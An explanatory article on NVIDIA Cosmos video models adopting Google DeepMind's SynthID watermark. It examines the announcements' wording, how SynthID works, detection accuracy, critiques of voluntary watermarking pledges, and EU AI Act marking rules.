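# NVIDIA Cosmos and Google DeepMind's SynthID Video Watermark

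## What NVIDIA and Google announced in March 2025

NVIDIA Cosmos is a family of AI models that generate video and predict how physical scenes develop. NVIDIA, the American chip company, builds it mainly for developers who train and test robots and self-driving cars. On 18 March 2025, during NVIDIA's GTC conference in San Jose, NVIDIA and Google announced that Cosmos videos would carry SynthID, an invisible watermark made by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Software can detect the watermark and so identify a video as AI-generated. Google called its use in Cosmos the first external deployment of the technology. The companies published several accounts that day, which differ on whether the watermark was already running and which Cosmos videos would get it.

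### Cosmos and the two ways to get it

NVIDIA launched Cosmos on 6 January 2025 at CES, the technology trade show in Las Vegas. In the launch release, NVIDIA (2025) presented the Cosmos models as a way to make large amounts of realistic training video for "physical AI", its term for systems such as robots and cars that sense the world and act on it. These systems need recordings that pair what a machine sees with what it does. Such recordings are expensive to collect, and an untrained robot that explores on its own can damage itself and its surroundings.

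A world foundation model simulates real surroundings. NVIDIA's technical paper, *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), defines it as a model W that takes the video observed so far, x₀:ₜ, and a "perturbation" cₜ, and predicts the next observation, x̂ₜ₊₁ = W(x₀:ₜ, cₜ). The perturbation can be a robot's action, a random disturbance or a written description of what happens next. To train the models, NVIDIA gathered about 20 million hours of raw video and cut it down to roughly 100 million clips. Driving made up 11% of the material, hand motion and object manipulation 16%, and natural scenes 20%.

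NVIDIA proposed several uses for the output. A developer could test a robot's control software inside the generated world before risking hardware, or let the robot simulate several courses of action and pick the best. Cosmos could also produce synthetic video for training other models. The paper lists these as possibilities and has no experiments on them, but companies were already trying some. NVIDIA (2025) reported in a second Cosmos release that by March the robotics company 1X was using the models to train its humanoid robot NEO Gamma. The clips can look like ordinary footage. One sample prompt in the technical paper describes a multi-car pile-up on a foggy highway.

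Since its launch, developers have been able to get Cosmos in two ways, and a watermark's coverage depends on which one they use. They can use a hosted endpoint through build.nvidia.com, NVIDIA's API catalog, with the model running on NVIDIA's servers. A user sends a prompt and gets back a finished video, so NVIDIA can process the file before anyone else has it. Developers can also download the open weights, the model's trained parameters, from sites such as Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models. In a launch blog post, NVIDIA said that researchers and companies of any size could use the models freely, including commercially. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model on their own machines and can change it, and NVIDIA never handles the resulting video.

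NVIDIA's product name "NIM microservice" does not alone show whose servers run the model. A NIM microservice is a model packaged as a software container with a standard interface. NVIDIA can host the container, but NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the Cosmos version explains that a customer's IT team can also run it in its own environment. The words "on build.nvidia.com" refer to the copy that NVIDIA hosts.

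Both routes are still available for the current generation, Cosmos 3, which NVIDIA released on 31 May 2026 according to its *LLM Info* page. NVIDIA's model page for one version, *cosmos3-nano*, offers a free hosted endpoint and a downloadable NIM, and the technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026), points readers to the weights on Hugging Face.

### Watermarks, metadata and provenance

The provenance of a video is where it came from and how someone made or edited it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes establishing provenance from detecting AI-generated content. An ordinary AI detector examines a file for traces typical of generated media and guesses whether AI made it. Even a very good guess usually wouldn't show whose model made the file. A watermark here is a signal that a model's operator deliberately hides in the pixels, and the matching detector looks only for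 that signal. SynthID marks the pixels of every video frame, according to Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024).

The main alternative is signed metadata, for which the industry standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A C2PA record, called a Content Credential, contains statements about the file (for example, that someone created or edited it), a claim that connects those statements to a signer, and the signer's digital signature (C2PA, 2025). It must also include a "hard binding", a cryptographic link to the exact contents of the file, so that any later change to the file invalidates the record. Anyone with suitable software can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since, but the signature doesn't prove that the statements are true.

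Metadata holds far more detail than a watermark but is far easier to lose. Gowal and colleagues note that people often strip it by accident and can easily remove it on purpose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), which explains why the company uses both methods, lists uploads, file format changes, resizing and screenshots among the things that can break it. If someone films the foggy pile-up off a screen and posts the recording, the Content Credential stays with the original file. A watermark in the pixels may survive in the recording, but it contains no signed edit history.

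NVIDIA and Google announced only the watermark in March 2025. None of their texts from that day mentions C2PA.

### The texts of 18 March

The companies issued a joint press release in two slightly different versions, one from NVIDIA (2025) and one from Google Cloud, *NVIDIA, Alphabet and Google Collaborate* (2025). NVIDIA also issued a separate release about new Cosmos models, and Google (2025) covered the partnership on its company blog. Two months later, on 20 May, Google DeepMind vice president Pushmeet Kohli gave Google's most precise description of the arrangement in *SynthID Detector* (2025), a post about a new checking tool.

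| Text | How far along the watermark was | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Joint release, NVIDIA's version | NVIDIA "will be the first external user" | "outputs from NVIDIA Cosmos world foundation models, available on build.nvidia.com" |
| Joint release, Google Cloud's version | The same, plus "will be the first industry partner to adopt SynthID" | The same |
| Cosmos release, NVIDIA | NVIDIA "is collaborating with Google DeepMind to integrate SynthID" | Outputs from the "NIM microservice featured on build.nvidia.com" |
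| Company blog, Google | NVIDIA "has employed" SynthID | The "Cosmos video generation platform" |
| Post of 20 May 2025, Kohli | "We partnered with NVIDIA to watermark videos" | The "preview NIM microservice on build.nvidia.com" |

That day's announcements variously described the watermark as planned, in progress and complete. The first two descriptions are compatible, but the third conflicts with them. Google presented the completed work as something NVIDIA had announced that day, yet neither of NVIDIA's releases contains such a statement. The joint release is also slightly inconsistent, as it follows the "will be" sentence with one in the present tense, stating that SynthID "helps preserve the integrity" of Cosmos outputs.

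NVIDIA ran the servers, so its wording is the better guide to the state of the work, and it suggests that the integration was unfinished on 18 March. Neither company gave a completion date. Both NVIDIA releases also end with the warning, usual for a listed company, that statements about the benefits and availability of its technology are forward-looking and may not come true. By Google's account, the watermark was in use within about two months. Kohli wrote in his May post that, thanks to the partnership, content beyond Google's own now "has SynthID embedded in it".

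The difference in breadth has lasted longer. NVIDIA uses "Cosmos platform" for the whole offering, including the downloadable models, so anyone who read only Google's blog could reasonably conclude that every Cosmos video would carry the watermark. The joint release allows the same conclusion because the comma in "Cosmos world foundation models, available on build.nvidia.com" makes the phrase ambiguous. It can mean all the models, with a note on where to find them, or only the models as NVIDIA serves them from that site.

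NVIDIA's Cosmos release is much harder to misread. In it, NVIDIA promises guardrails "across all Cosmos WFMs" (world foundation models), and in the next sentence it promises SynthID only for the microservice on build.nvidia.com. A few lines later, NVIDIA offers two of its model lines, Cosmos Predict and Cosmos Transfer, openly on Hugging Face and GitHub, but does not mention watermarking their output.

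In March 2025, NVIDIA and Google almost certainly promised watermarking only for NVIDIA's hosted service, not for the copies of Cosmos that other people run. This narrow reading rests on the wording that NVIDIA, which operates the models, used in its release about them. Google adopted that wording in May, when Kohli added the word "preview". On its page for Cosmos developers, NVIDIA also credits the collaboration with Google DeepMind for watermarking videos "from the NVIDIA API catalog".

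### The watermark Cosmos already had

According to NVIDIA, hosted Cosmos videos had a watermark before SynthID. NVIDIA wrote in its January blog post that the models on its API catalog "feature an inbuilt watermarking system" for identifying AI-generated sequences, and in its 6 January launch release that videos from the catalog "include invisible watermarks". Both statements are in the present tense, ten weeks before the announcement with Google. NVIDIA did not name the system or its maker in either text, or explain how anyone could check for the watermark.

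This earlier watermark also seems to have been limited to the hosted service. The technical paper's chapter on safeguards covers a keyword blocklist, a classifier for harmful prompts, a second classifier for harmful video and a filter that blurs faces, but not a watermark. In the launch release, NVIDIA encouraged developers to "further enhance guardrail and watermarking solutions" in their own applications, which left at least part of the job to them.

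Neither company appears to have explained what happened to the January system. SynthID may have replaced it, or the two may run side by side. The January watermark may also have been an early version of SynthID that neither company had announced yet. That would explain why Google wrote "has employed" in March, but it is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA saying the same day that it was still "collaborating" to integrate the tool. The developer page credits Google DeepMind and does not mention an earlier system.

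If the January claim was accurate, hosted Cosmos videos always had a watermark, and the partnership gave them a better-known one that Google also uses on the output of its own models. That is an improvement, but a smaller one than adding SynthID to videos that had no watermark.

### In what sense NVIDIA was first

SynthID is a family of tools, and Google had already let outsiders use parts of it, so Google's phrase "first external deployment" needs qualifying.

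SynthID marked only images when it launched in August 2023. *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (Gowal and Kohli, 2023) announced a test version for a limited number of customers of Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI. These customers were outside Google, but they were making images with Google's own model, Imagen, on Google's own service, so this was not an external deployment. In the same post, Gowal and Kohli said they hoped to make SynthID available to third parties "in the near future".

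The text watermark is a more serious problem for the claim. Google DeepMind released it as open source with Hugging Face in October 2024, five months before the NVIDIA announcement. Hugging Face also offered an interactive demonstration. *Introducing SynthID Text* (Hugging Face, 2024) describes the procedure. A developer picks a private list of random numbers as keys (the post recommends 20 to 30), sets one other parameter, and adds this configuration to the usual command for generating text with a language model. The developer then trains a detector for that configuration, ideally on at least 10,000 examples. None of these steps requires a partnership with Google, or even Google's knowledge.

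Taken literally, "first external user of SynthID" is wrong, or at best impossible to establish. The joint release also lists text among the things SynthID marks, which makes the claim harder to defend. The claim does hold for the image and video watermark, which Google had not published for anyone to use. Gowal and colleagues describe a version of the image tool for outside organisations that is available only through partnerships, and there is no record of another company applying that kind of SynthID watermark to its own model's output before NVIDIA did. Google Cloud's version of the joint release uses a more accurate phrase, "first industry partner". Kohli used similar wording in May 2025, when he noted that the text tool was already open source and then called the NVIDIA deal the first step towards "an ecosystem of industry partners".

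Some later press reports give the wrong date for NVIDIA's adoption of SynthID. In May 2026 OpenAI, the voice-generation company ElevenLabs and the South Korean internet company Kakao joined as SynthID partners. Ars Technica, in *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia*, said that only Google's models applied the watermark so far and that Nvidia "will implement" it in Cosmos. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026) counted NVIDIA among the adopters of "recent months". Both put the adoption more than a year too late. The mistake is easy to make because Google tends to list its partners together without dates, as it did that July in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026). But when Google DeepMind (2026) welcomed the three new partners on X, it described them as adding to momentum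 "we started with @NVIDIA".

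## The case for marking Cosmos videos, and how SynthID works

### The companies' reasons

In their joint release of 18 March, NVIDIA (2025) and Google said the watermark would help "safeguard against misinformation and misattribution" and would protect intellectual property "by identifying AI-generated content". They also promised that it would not reduce video quality. Both purposes are Google's usual reasons for SynthID. Kohli wrote in May that Google had built the tools to "help minimise misinformation and misattribution". Neither company adapted the argument to Cosmos, whose videos are mostly used to train robots and cars.

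Misinformation is a smaller worry with Cosmos than with a consumer video app. A carmaker that generates ten thousand clips of night driving will usually feed them to its own software, and few people will watch them. The face-blurring filter also makes Cosmos a poor tool for faking a politician's speech. But a false story about an event doesn't need a recognisable face. The foggy pile-up in NVIDIA's sample prompt could pass for news footage, and a fake clip of a robotaxi running a red light could embarrass its operator.

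Misattribution, which includes passing off a generated video as a recording, is a more relevant concern for Cosmos, and people in robotics have their own reasons to do it. A start-up could present a generated clip as footage of its robot at work, or a data supplier could sell generated driving scenes as recorded ones. A buyer with access to a detector could catch either deception if the clip came from NVIDIA's hosted service.

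The intellectual property argument is hard to assess because the companies did not say whose property they meant. A watermark can show that a video came from Cosmos, but not who owns the video or whose footage NVIDIA used to train the models, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying the file. Gowal and colleagues make weaker claims for the technology than those in the release, writing that their system alone will not solve misinformation, impersonation or copyright tracking.

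Preserving quality is a requirement for the watermark rather than a reason to add one, and it is harder to judge when the videos are used as training data. Google mainly has people check for a loss of quality. In some studies, members of the SynthID team compared marked and unmarked copies of an image side by side and tried to identify the marked one. They wanted a success rate close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. In others, outside raters saw only one version of each image and looked for visible flaws.

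Google's studies of human raters suit videos that people watch, but a robot's vision system is a neural network, and a watermark is a pattern designed for a neural network to detect. If every synthetic frame has the pattern and no recorded frame does, a vision system could in principle learn to treat the two kinds of video differently, which a developer using synthetic video in place of real video would not want. There is no evidence that SynthID has this effect, but the studies can't rule it out.

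### Finding generated video in training data

Gowal and colleagues also mention using watermarks to check collected material, which suits Cosmos better than any use given in the release. They expect detectors to run orders of magnitude more often than the software that adds the marks, because social networks, search engines and people assembling training data will all want to make these checks.

The video collection NVIDIA gathered for Cosmos is too large for anyone to inspect by eye, and as generated video spreads, such collections will contain more of it. Generated video can get the physics wrong, which is a serious defect in material meant to teach a model how objects move. With a detector, a developer could remove the marked clips, or label them and control their share of the dataset.

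This use requires bulk access to a detector. Google's public checking site wouldn't work because its terms ban automated bulk checks, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

### How SynthID adds and finds the mark

Google's most detailed account of SynthID is an October 2025 paper by Gowal and colleagues, which covers the image version. The system has two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a finished image and returns a copy with the watermark in it. The decoder scores how likely any image is to contain the watermark, without needing the original image or the prompt.

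Some other methods build the watermark into the generation process. They can avoid any loss of quality, but they tie the mark to one model, so a company with many models may need many detectors. Google accepted a small change to the pixels so that the mark would work on the output of any model, including models that don't exist yet. This made SynthID easy to offer to NVIDIA, because Google's encoder works without any information about how Cosmos works. SynthID does add a processing step after generation. Google aims to keep the added time to a single-digit percentage, and with video, much of the marking can happen while the model is still generating.

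Google trains the encoder and decoder together. Let x be an image, f the encoder, g the decoder, and τ a randomly chosen edit, such as a crop or a change of brightness. Training searches for the f and g that solve:

min E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

The right answer is +1 for a marked image and −1 for an unmarked one, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) penalises the decoder for missing the mark in an edited image, and ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) penalises it for reporting a mark that isn't there. E is the average over many images and edits. d measures how different the original and the marked copy look, and the condition at the end limits that difference to at most ε.

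The mark can survive ordinary handling, such as cropping and compression, because the random edits in training favour patterns that remain readable afterwards. Without those edits, the encoder could hide the signal in fine detail that the first round of compression would erase.

After training, Google uses images set aside for the purpose to choose a threshold that turns the decoder's score into a yes or no. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Gowal and colleagues also describe letting the system decline to answer when the evidence is unclear.

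The encoder also adapts the watermark to each image. During training, Google penalises marks that would still work if copied onto a different picture. This matters when someone wants to discredit a genuine recording by making it look AI-generated.

### Robustness, quality and payload

A watermark can carry a payload, a string of bits that the decoder reads out. Gowal and colleagues describe a trade-off between payload size, robustness and image quality. A more visible mark is easier to detect after heavy editing and has room for more bits, so Google has to give up some robustness or payload to keep the mark invisible.

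The balance also depends on the picture. Images with little structure, few colours or low contrast are harder to mark invisibly. Fog on a highway and a plain warehouse wall are probably difficult cases. Google can choose not to mark nearly uniform images.

When several companies use SynthID, a detector without payloads could report that the watermark was present but not whose model made the file. Gowal and colleagues write that payloads need to distinguish between customers when Google offers the system as a service. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reported that Google's Gemini app finds only marks from Google's own tools, and OpenAI's checking site finds only marks from OpenAI's. This is consistent with the use of payloads, although separate versions of the watermark could produce the same result.

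Reading a payload is harder than detecting a mark. SynthID-O, the variant that Google offers to partners, carries 136 bits. In Google's tests, the decoder read 98.07% of individual bits correctly under the harshest edits. If bit errors were independent, it would read all 136 correctly only about 7% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because errors tend to concentrate in the most damaged images. Google also doesn't need every bit to identify a company, since a few bits can distinguish a handful of partners and the encoder can repeat them across the payload.

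Google DeepMind based its video watermark on the image tool. Because the mark is in every frame, a short excerpt, or even one still, should contain it. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that SynthID handles the audio track separately, so Google's tools can find a watermark in a video's sound but not in its picture.

### Google's test of the partner version

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of images for computer vision research. They applied 30 kinds of edit, including colour changes, added noise, overlaid text or logos, rotations, and combinations of edits. They ran one round with the strength of each edit chosen at random within a set range, and another with the most severe setting. They set each detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images, averaged over the severe edits.

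The next best method overall was Watermark Anything, from Meta. The table gives the share of marked images that each method found.

| Edits | SynthID-O, random strength | SynthID-O, harshest | Watermark Anything, random strength | Watermark Anything, harshest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 99.98% | 99.72% | 90.62% | 83.37% |
| Spatial changes | 99.98% | 99.97% | 84.34% | 76.04% |
| Added noise | 99.98% | 99.96% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
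| Combinations | 99.96% | 98.06% | 96.08% | 55.96% |

Most of SynthID-O's advantage comes from handling spatial changes and combinations of changes. These are common in practice, since someone reposting a picture may crop it, add a caption and compress it again. Watermark Anything did slightly better on noise, but its payload is only 32 bits. In a separate study with human raters, SynthID-O also added the fewest visible flaws of any method, so its robustness did not come from a more visible mark.

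The 99.72% figure is not a reliable estimate of the detection rate for Cosmos videos. Google was testing its own product, using a list of edits it drew up while developing SynthID, which may favour SynthID over methods that other teams trained for other conditions. The test covered ordinary edits but not deliberate attempts to remove the mark. It also used still images, so it doesn't measure how well the mark survives video compression, which stores many frames as changes from their neighbours and discards fine detail. Neither NVIDIA nor Google appears to have said which SynthID variant Cosmos uses. SynthID-O is a reasonable guess because Google offers it to partners, but the Cosmos deal came seven months before the paper.

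The results show that an invisible mark can survive many kinds of everyday edits to photographs. A Cosmos clip could therefore plausibly keep its mark through ordinary reposting, but the results don't establish how often.

### How many flags would be correct

A detector's usefulness also depends on how rare marked videos are. Suppose a platform checks a million videos, and 100 of them carry the watermark. At the rates in Google's test, the detector would find about 100 marked videos. It would also wrongly flag 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct.

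The 0.1% is the benchmark's setting, and there is no public evidence that Google uses the same threshold in its products. Gowal and colleagues say they care about false positive rates far below 1%. Rijo gives no accuracy rates for Google's checking site and quotes only its statement that false alarms happen "in very rare cases". In the example, half of the flags would be correct at a false positive rate of about 0.01%, and 99% would be correct at about 0.0001%. A company could also require a recognisable payload before acting on a flag, which should remove many false alarms.

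The example treats each video as a single item with a single chance of error. A video has hundreds of frames, and its real error rate depends on how the detector combines their scores.

The same detector would be much more reliable for a journalist checking a small number of suspicious clips. If 100 out of 1,000 such clips carried the mark, it would find nearly all of them and wrongly flag about one of the remaining 900. False alarms also matter less to someone cleaning a training set. A developer who throws away 1,000 good clips out of a million loses only 0.1% of the data, but a platform that labels 1,000 genuine videos "AI-generated" gives 1,000 people good reason to complain. Google's reported rates are good enough for both of these uses, but automatically labelling every video on a platform would need a much stricter threshold.

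### Why a shared mark gains value

A watermark is more useful when many companies use it. Someone who finds a suspicious video rarely knows which model made it, and won't try a dozen checking tools. If most AI companies used one mark, a single check would cover most of them. People would then have more reason to check, and other companies would have more reason to join. Google (2026) made this argument in *5 Takeaways from Google I/O 2026*, a summary of its developer conference that May, writing that verification "only works at scale if more partners decide to watermark" their own content.

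NVIDIA was the only outside company in the scheme for more than a year, until OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs joined in May 2026. Of the three, OpenAI expanded coverage the most because so many people use its products. It first watermarked images made through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface, then added audio on 31 July. A week earlier, Massin (2026) had also named Apple as a partner in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*.

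However, a company can join SynthID before Google's checking site recognises its media. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the site recognised media from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon". ElevenLabs was not on the list, although Google had announced its participation five months earlier.

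The amount of marked material has grown quickly. Kohli reported over 10 billion pieces of content in May 2025, and the total had passed 20 billion by that November, according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. InfoQ reported over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio in May 2026. By October, Constantin reported more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio. The early totals count "pieces of content" and the later ones separate out audio, so they aren't exactly comparable, but this difference is far too small to explain the growth.

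These totals don't show how much came from Cosmos. The share is probably tiny, since Cosmos is a specialist tool and SynthID also marks the output of Google's mass-market products. NVIDIA therefore added little to the network's coverage, though it gave Google a first partner to cite.

Cosmos gains more from the network than it contributes. Someone who suspects that a crash video made with Cosmos came from one of Google's models can upload it to Google's site and learn that it carries the watermark, even if they have never heard of Cosmos.

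## The case that watermarking is a weak safety commitment

Hardly anyone outside the two companies seems to have publicly assessed the Cosmos deal, and most coverage repeats the announcements. InfoQ (2026) mentioned NVIDIA's adoption only in passing, in an article about a Google detection product. *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia*, in Ars Technica, came closest to a verdict, but it assessed the new partners as a group. It pointed out that many public models still add no watermark and that anyone can train an open one, then called the expansion "a step in the right direction". The more serious criticism is about watermarks and voluntary pledges in general, and some of it applies to Cosmos better than the rest.

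### What NVIDIA promised in 2023

NVIDIA had made a broader promise about AI-generated media 18 months before the announcement with Google. On 12 September 2023 the White House (2023) announced that NVIDIA and seven other companies, including Adobe, IBM and Stability AI, had made voluntary commitments on AI. Google, OpenAI and five others had made similar ones in July. The commitments are not legally binding, according to Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* (2023).

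The fifth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) is about telling users when audio or visual content is AI-generated. Companies agree to develop "robust mechanisms" for this, using provenance data, watermarks or both. The mark should identify the service or model that made the content, but need not identify the user. Companies also agree to build tools that check whether content came from their system, and to work with the rest of the industry on a common technical framework.

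The SynthID deal matches this commitment fairly well, since it gave NVIDIA a watermark, a detector and an industry partner. But the commitment is loose enough that a much weaker effort might also have satisfied it. It has no deadline, no minimum detection rate and no requirement to report progress. It exempts content that people can readily tell from reality. It also covers only systems "within scope", and the scope clause limits commitments about particular models to those "overall more powerful" than the company's most advanced existing model. That test would be hard to apply to Cosmos, because a video generator and a language model have no common scale of power.

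Observers disagreed from the start about the value of such promises. When the first seven companies signed in July 2023, James Steyer, head of the media ratings organisation Common Sense Media, said that many tech companies "do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge", as reported in Dawn's *Tech titans promise watermarks to identify AI creations*. *Now Let's See Action*, an open letter from the following week, was more hopeful. It argued that most of the commitments were too vague to measure, but that watermarking was concrete enough to test whether the voluntary approach worked.

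### Watermarks in NVIDIA's risk framework

In its March 2025 Cosmos release, NVIDIA linked the models' guardrails to its own "trustworthy AI principles". Five months later it had a written policy for applying those principles to its most capable models. In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) explain that watermarks let people trace output to a particular model version or developer. They add that several open-source watermarking tools "may be used" on content from NVIDIA's models. They describe the prompt and video filters in Cosmos in some detail but do not name SynthID.

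A watermark also appears in their example of how to assess a model that could spread disinformation. NVIDIA scores each hazard with a formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Each of the three factors can reach 4, so the worst possible score is 64. Hazards that are harder to detect get higher detectability scores. The example starts at 49 and falls to 5 after NVIDIA blocks toxic prompts, limits how fast users can send requests and adds an invisible watermark. These figures are illustrative, and the published scales can't produce a 49.

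The watermark affects only the detectability score, which ranges from 2 for a hidden fault to 0.5 for a hazard that is easy to detect. Even if a watermark moved the score from 2 to 0.5, total risk would fall by at most 60%, and by less than 40% for a hazard that occurs at random. Risk falls by about 90% in the example, so the prompt filter and the rate limit must account for most of the reduction. This estimate of the watermark's effect seems fair, since a watermark helps people recognise a fake after someone has made it.

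The policy does not require a watermark. Simkin and colleagues write that NVIDIA has too many kinds of model to enforce specific controls across all of them, so engineering teams choose their own. Oversight increases with a model's risk rating, which runs from 1 to 5. Models meant for robotics and transport, the main uses of Cosmos, normally get a 3, which means engineers document their safeguards and review them periodically. A business unit leader's approval is required only for ratings of 4 or higher. As written, the policy would probably let the Cosmos team drop SynthID without asking anyone more senior.

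### How researchers scored the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed all 16 companies that had signed the commitments by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't publish what it did.

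NVIDIA scored 50% overall, slightly below the average of 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. NVIDIA received its 100% on watermarking and provenance by default. Wang and colleagues judged each company by its flagship model, and NVIDIA's was a language model that makes no audio or images, so they awarded it all four points. Without those four indicators, NVIDIA would have scored 11 out of 26, or 42%.

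Many other companies benefited from the same rule, which helped raise the average score for watermarking to 92%, the highest of any commitment. Among the eight companies that did make audio or visual models, the average was 84%, still higher than for any other commitment.

However, the measure is lenient. Amazon earned its point for visual content partly on its own statement that every image and video from its Nova models carries a watermark. Cosmos came out six days after the study's cut-off date. If it had been eligible, NVIDIA might well have earned the same point through its announcement with Google, without anyone testing a video.

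### Who audits the promise

*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) argues that companies have good reasons to keep their watermarks hard to audit. Announcing a watermark improves a company's reputation at little cost. Making it robust and open to inspection is expensive and risky, because a public detector helps attackers learn to evade or forge the mark, and a restricted one needs secure systems to manage access. A company that marks its output may also lose users to rivals that don't. These incentives favor announcing a watermark and disclosing little about it, which the paper calls "symbolic compliance".

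The Cosmos announcement is open to this criticism because NVIDIA and Google do not appear to have published a detection rate or an error rate for Cosmos videos, or to have named an outside auditor. If the watermark failed on half of all hosted clips, the announcement would not oblige either company to tell anyone.

Nemecek and colleagues want shared technical requirements, independent testing and penalties, and they point to industries that already work this way. For example, accredited private laboratories test each encryption product against a published standard, the US standards agency NIST validates the results, and a public register lists the products that pass. Watermarks have no equivalent testing system. California's law asks for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible, but no standard yet sets a numerical threshold for this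 that a laboratory could test.

Still, a watermark can work well without a standard. Nemecek and colleagues tested five samples each of text, audio, images and video, plus two altered copies of every sample. For text and audio, the detectors found the watermark in nine of the ten originals but only one of the 20 altered copies. For images and video, they found it in all ten originals and 19 of the 20 altered copies. The sample was tiny, and the image and video watermarks came from open Meta tools rather than SynthID. But the poor results came from text and audio, so they are weak evidence against a watermark in video.

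The promise is also easier to check than it was in 2025, because Google's detector is now public. Anyone can generate a clip on NVIDIA's hosted service and upload it to the detector, which would show if NVIDIA had never added the watermark or had quietly dropped it. Outsiders still can't measure how often detection fails, because that would take thousands of clips and the detector's site bans bulk checks.

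### Unmarked generators and people who mean harm

A watermark on one company's videos is of limited use if most AI-generated media has none. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two images with each, usually one of "A PhD student" and one deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, then searched the files, the documentation and any available code for signs of marking.

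Only 19 of the 50 systems (38%) marked their images in a form that software could read. Twelve used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark, including Google's Gemini, which used both. Nine systems put a visible label on the image, but five of them let users remove it, sometimes for a fee, which left four systems (8%) whose label stayed on.

The large developers did much better. Eight of the ten companies that ran a service on their own model marked the output, compared with only two of ten systems hosted on Hugging Face. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs had adopted invisible watermarks for some of their models, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no watermark in images from many of the apps built on those models. This is a discouraging precedent for Cosmos, which NVIDIA also offers to other companies to build on.

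The 38% figure probably makes the problem look worse than it is today. It is a share of systems rather than images, so an obscure phone app counts as much as ChatGPT. Rijsbosch and colleagues could also test for only a few kinds of mark and may have missed others that companies had not disclosed. They collected their images before OpenAI joined SynthID and before the EU made marking compulsory. Even if adoption is still low, that is a better reason for more companies to start watermarking than for NVIDIA to stop.

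Low adoption also leaves people who want to deceive others with plenty of tools that don't add watermarks. Rijsbosch and colleagues expect that protecting society from these people will be "extremely difficult" because so much image-generation software is free and open. With Cosmos, such a person can avoid the watermark without switching models by using the downloadable version.

This objection is right that a watermark on the hosted service will rarely catch determined deceivers. The best reply is that many misleading videos don't start with one. One person may post a generated clip as a joke, and another may repost it as news. Developers can also filter out marked clips that end up in training data by accident, even if every serious fraudster avoids the watermark. How much the watermark helps against misinformation depends on how much fake footage comes from careless people, which nobody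 seems to have measured for Cosmos.

### Knowing the origin of a video is not knowing whether it is safe

A watermark can show that AI made a video, but not whether the video is misleading or harmful. A carmaker can keep a marked Cosmos clip of a crash in its test set without deceiving anyone. But a real recording of a crash with a false date and place can mislead millions of people, and it will have no AI watermark. Viewers who get used to checking for watermarks may also come to treat every unmarked video as genuine.

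A defender of the watermark can reply that the 2023 commitment was only to help users understand whether content is AI-generated. A watermark with a public detector does this, and NVIDIA has separate filters for harmful prompts and videos. The joint release with Google went further and promised help against misinformation. Google DeepMind's researchers concede that SynthID alone will not solve that problem, so the objection applies more to the promise than to the technology.

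The criticism also applies to calling the watermark a safety measure for Cosmos in particular. The most serious physical danger from Cosmos is probably a robot or car that behaves badly because it learned from unrealistic video. A watermark can help a developer find the synthetic clips, but someone still has to check whether the physics in them is right.

### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. The European Commission says the marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, allowing for cost and the state of the art. Organisations that use such systems to make deepfakes have a separate duty to disclose them. Rijsbosch and colleagues put the maximum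 fine at €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, and note that the law also applies to companies outside the EU whose systems people use there.

How far this applies to Cosmos depends on what counts as a "system". Rijsbosch and colleagues read Article 50 as covering apps and web tools, but not the models behind them. A model becomes a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. On this reading, a page on NVIDIA's site that generates video from a visitor's prompt is probably a system, with NVIDIA as its provider. Simkin and colleagues draw a similar line in NVIDIA's own risk policy. They treat model files and containers as less than a system, but accept that a web-based service with a user interface could count as one.

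A company that downloads Cosmos and builds a video app would then be the provider of that app and have to mark its output, even if it released the app under an open-source licence, because Article 50 has no exemption for open source. The law therefore seems to make NVIDIA responsible for roughly the same service on which it had promised to use SynthID. But this is an academic reading from 2025, and the Commission has since issued its own guidelines on the scope of Article 50.

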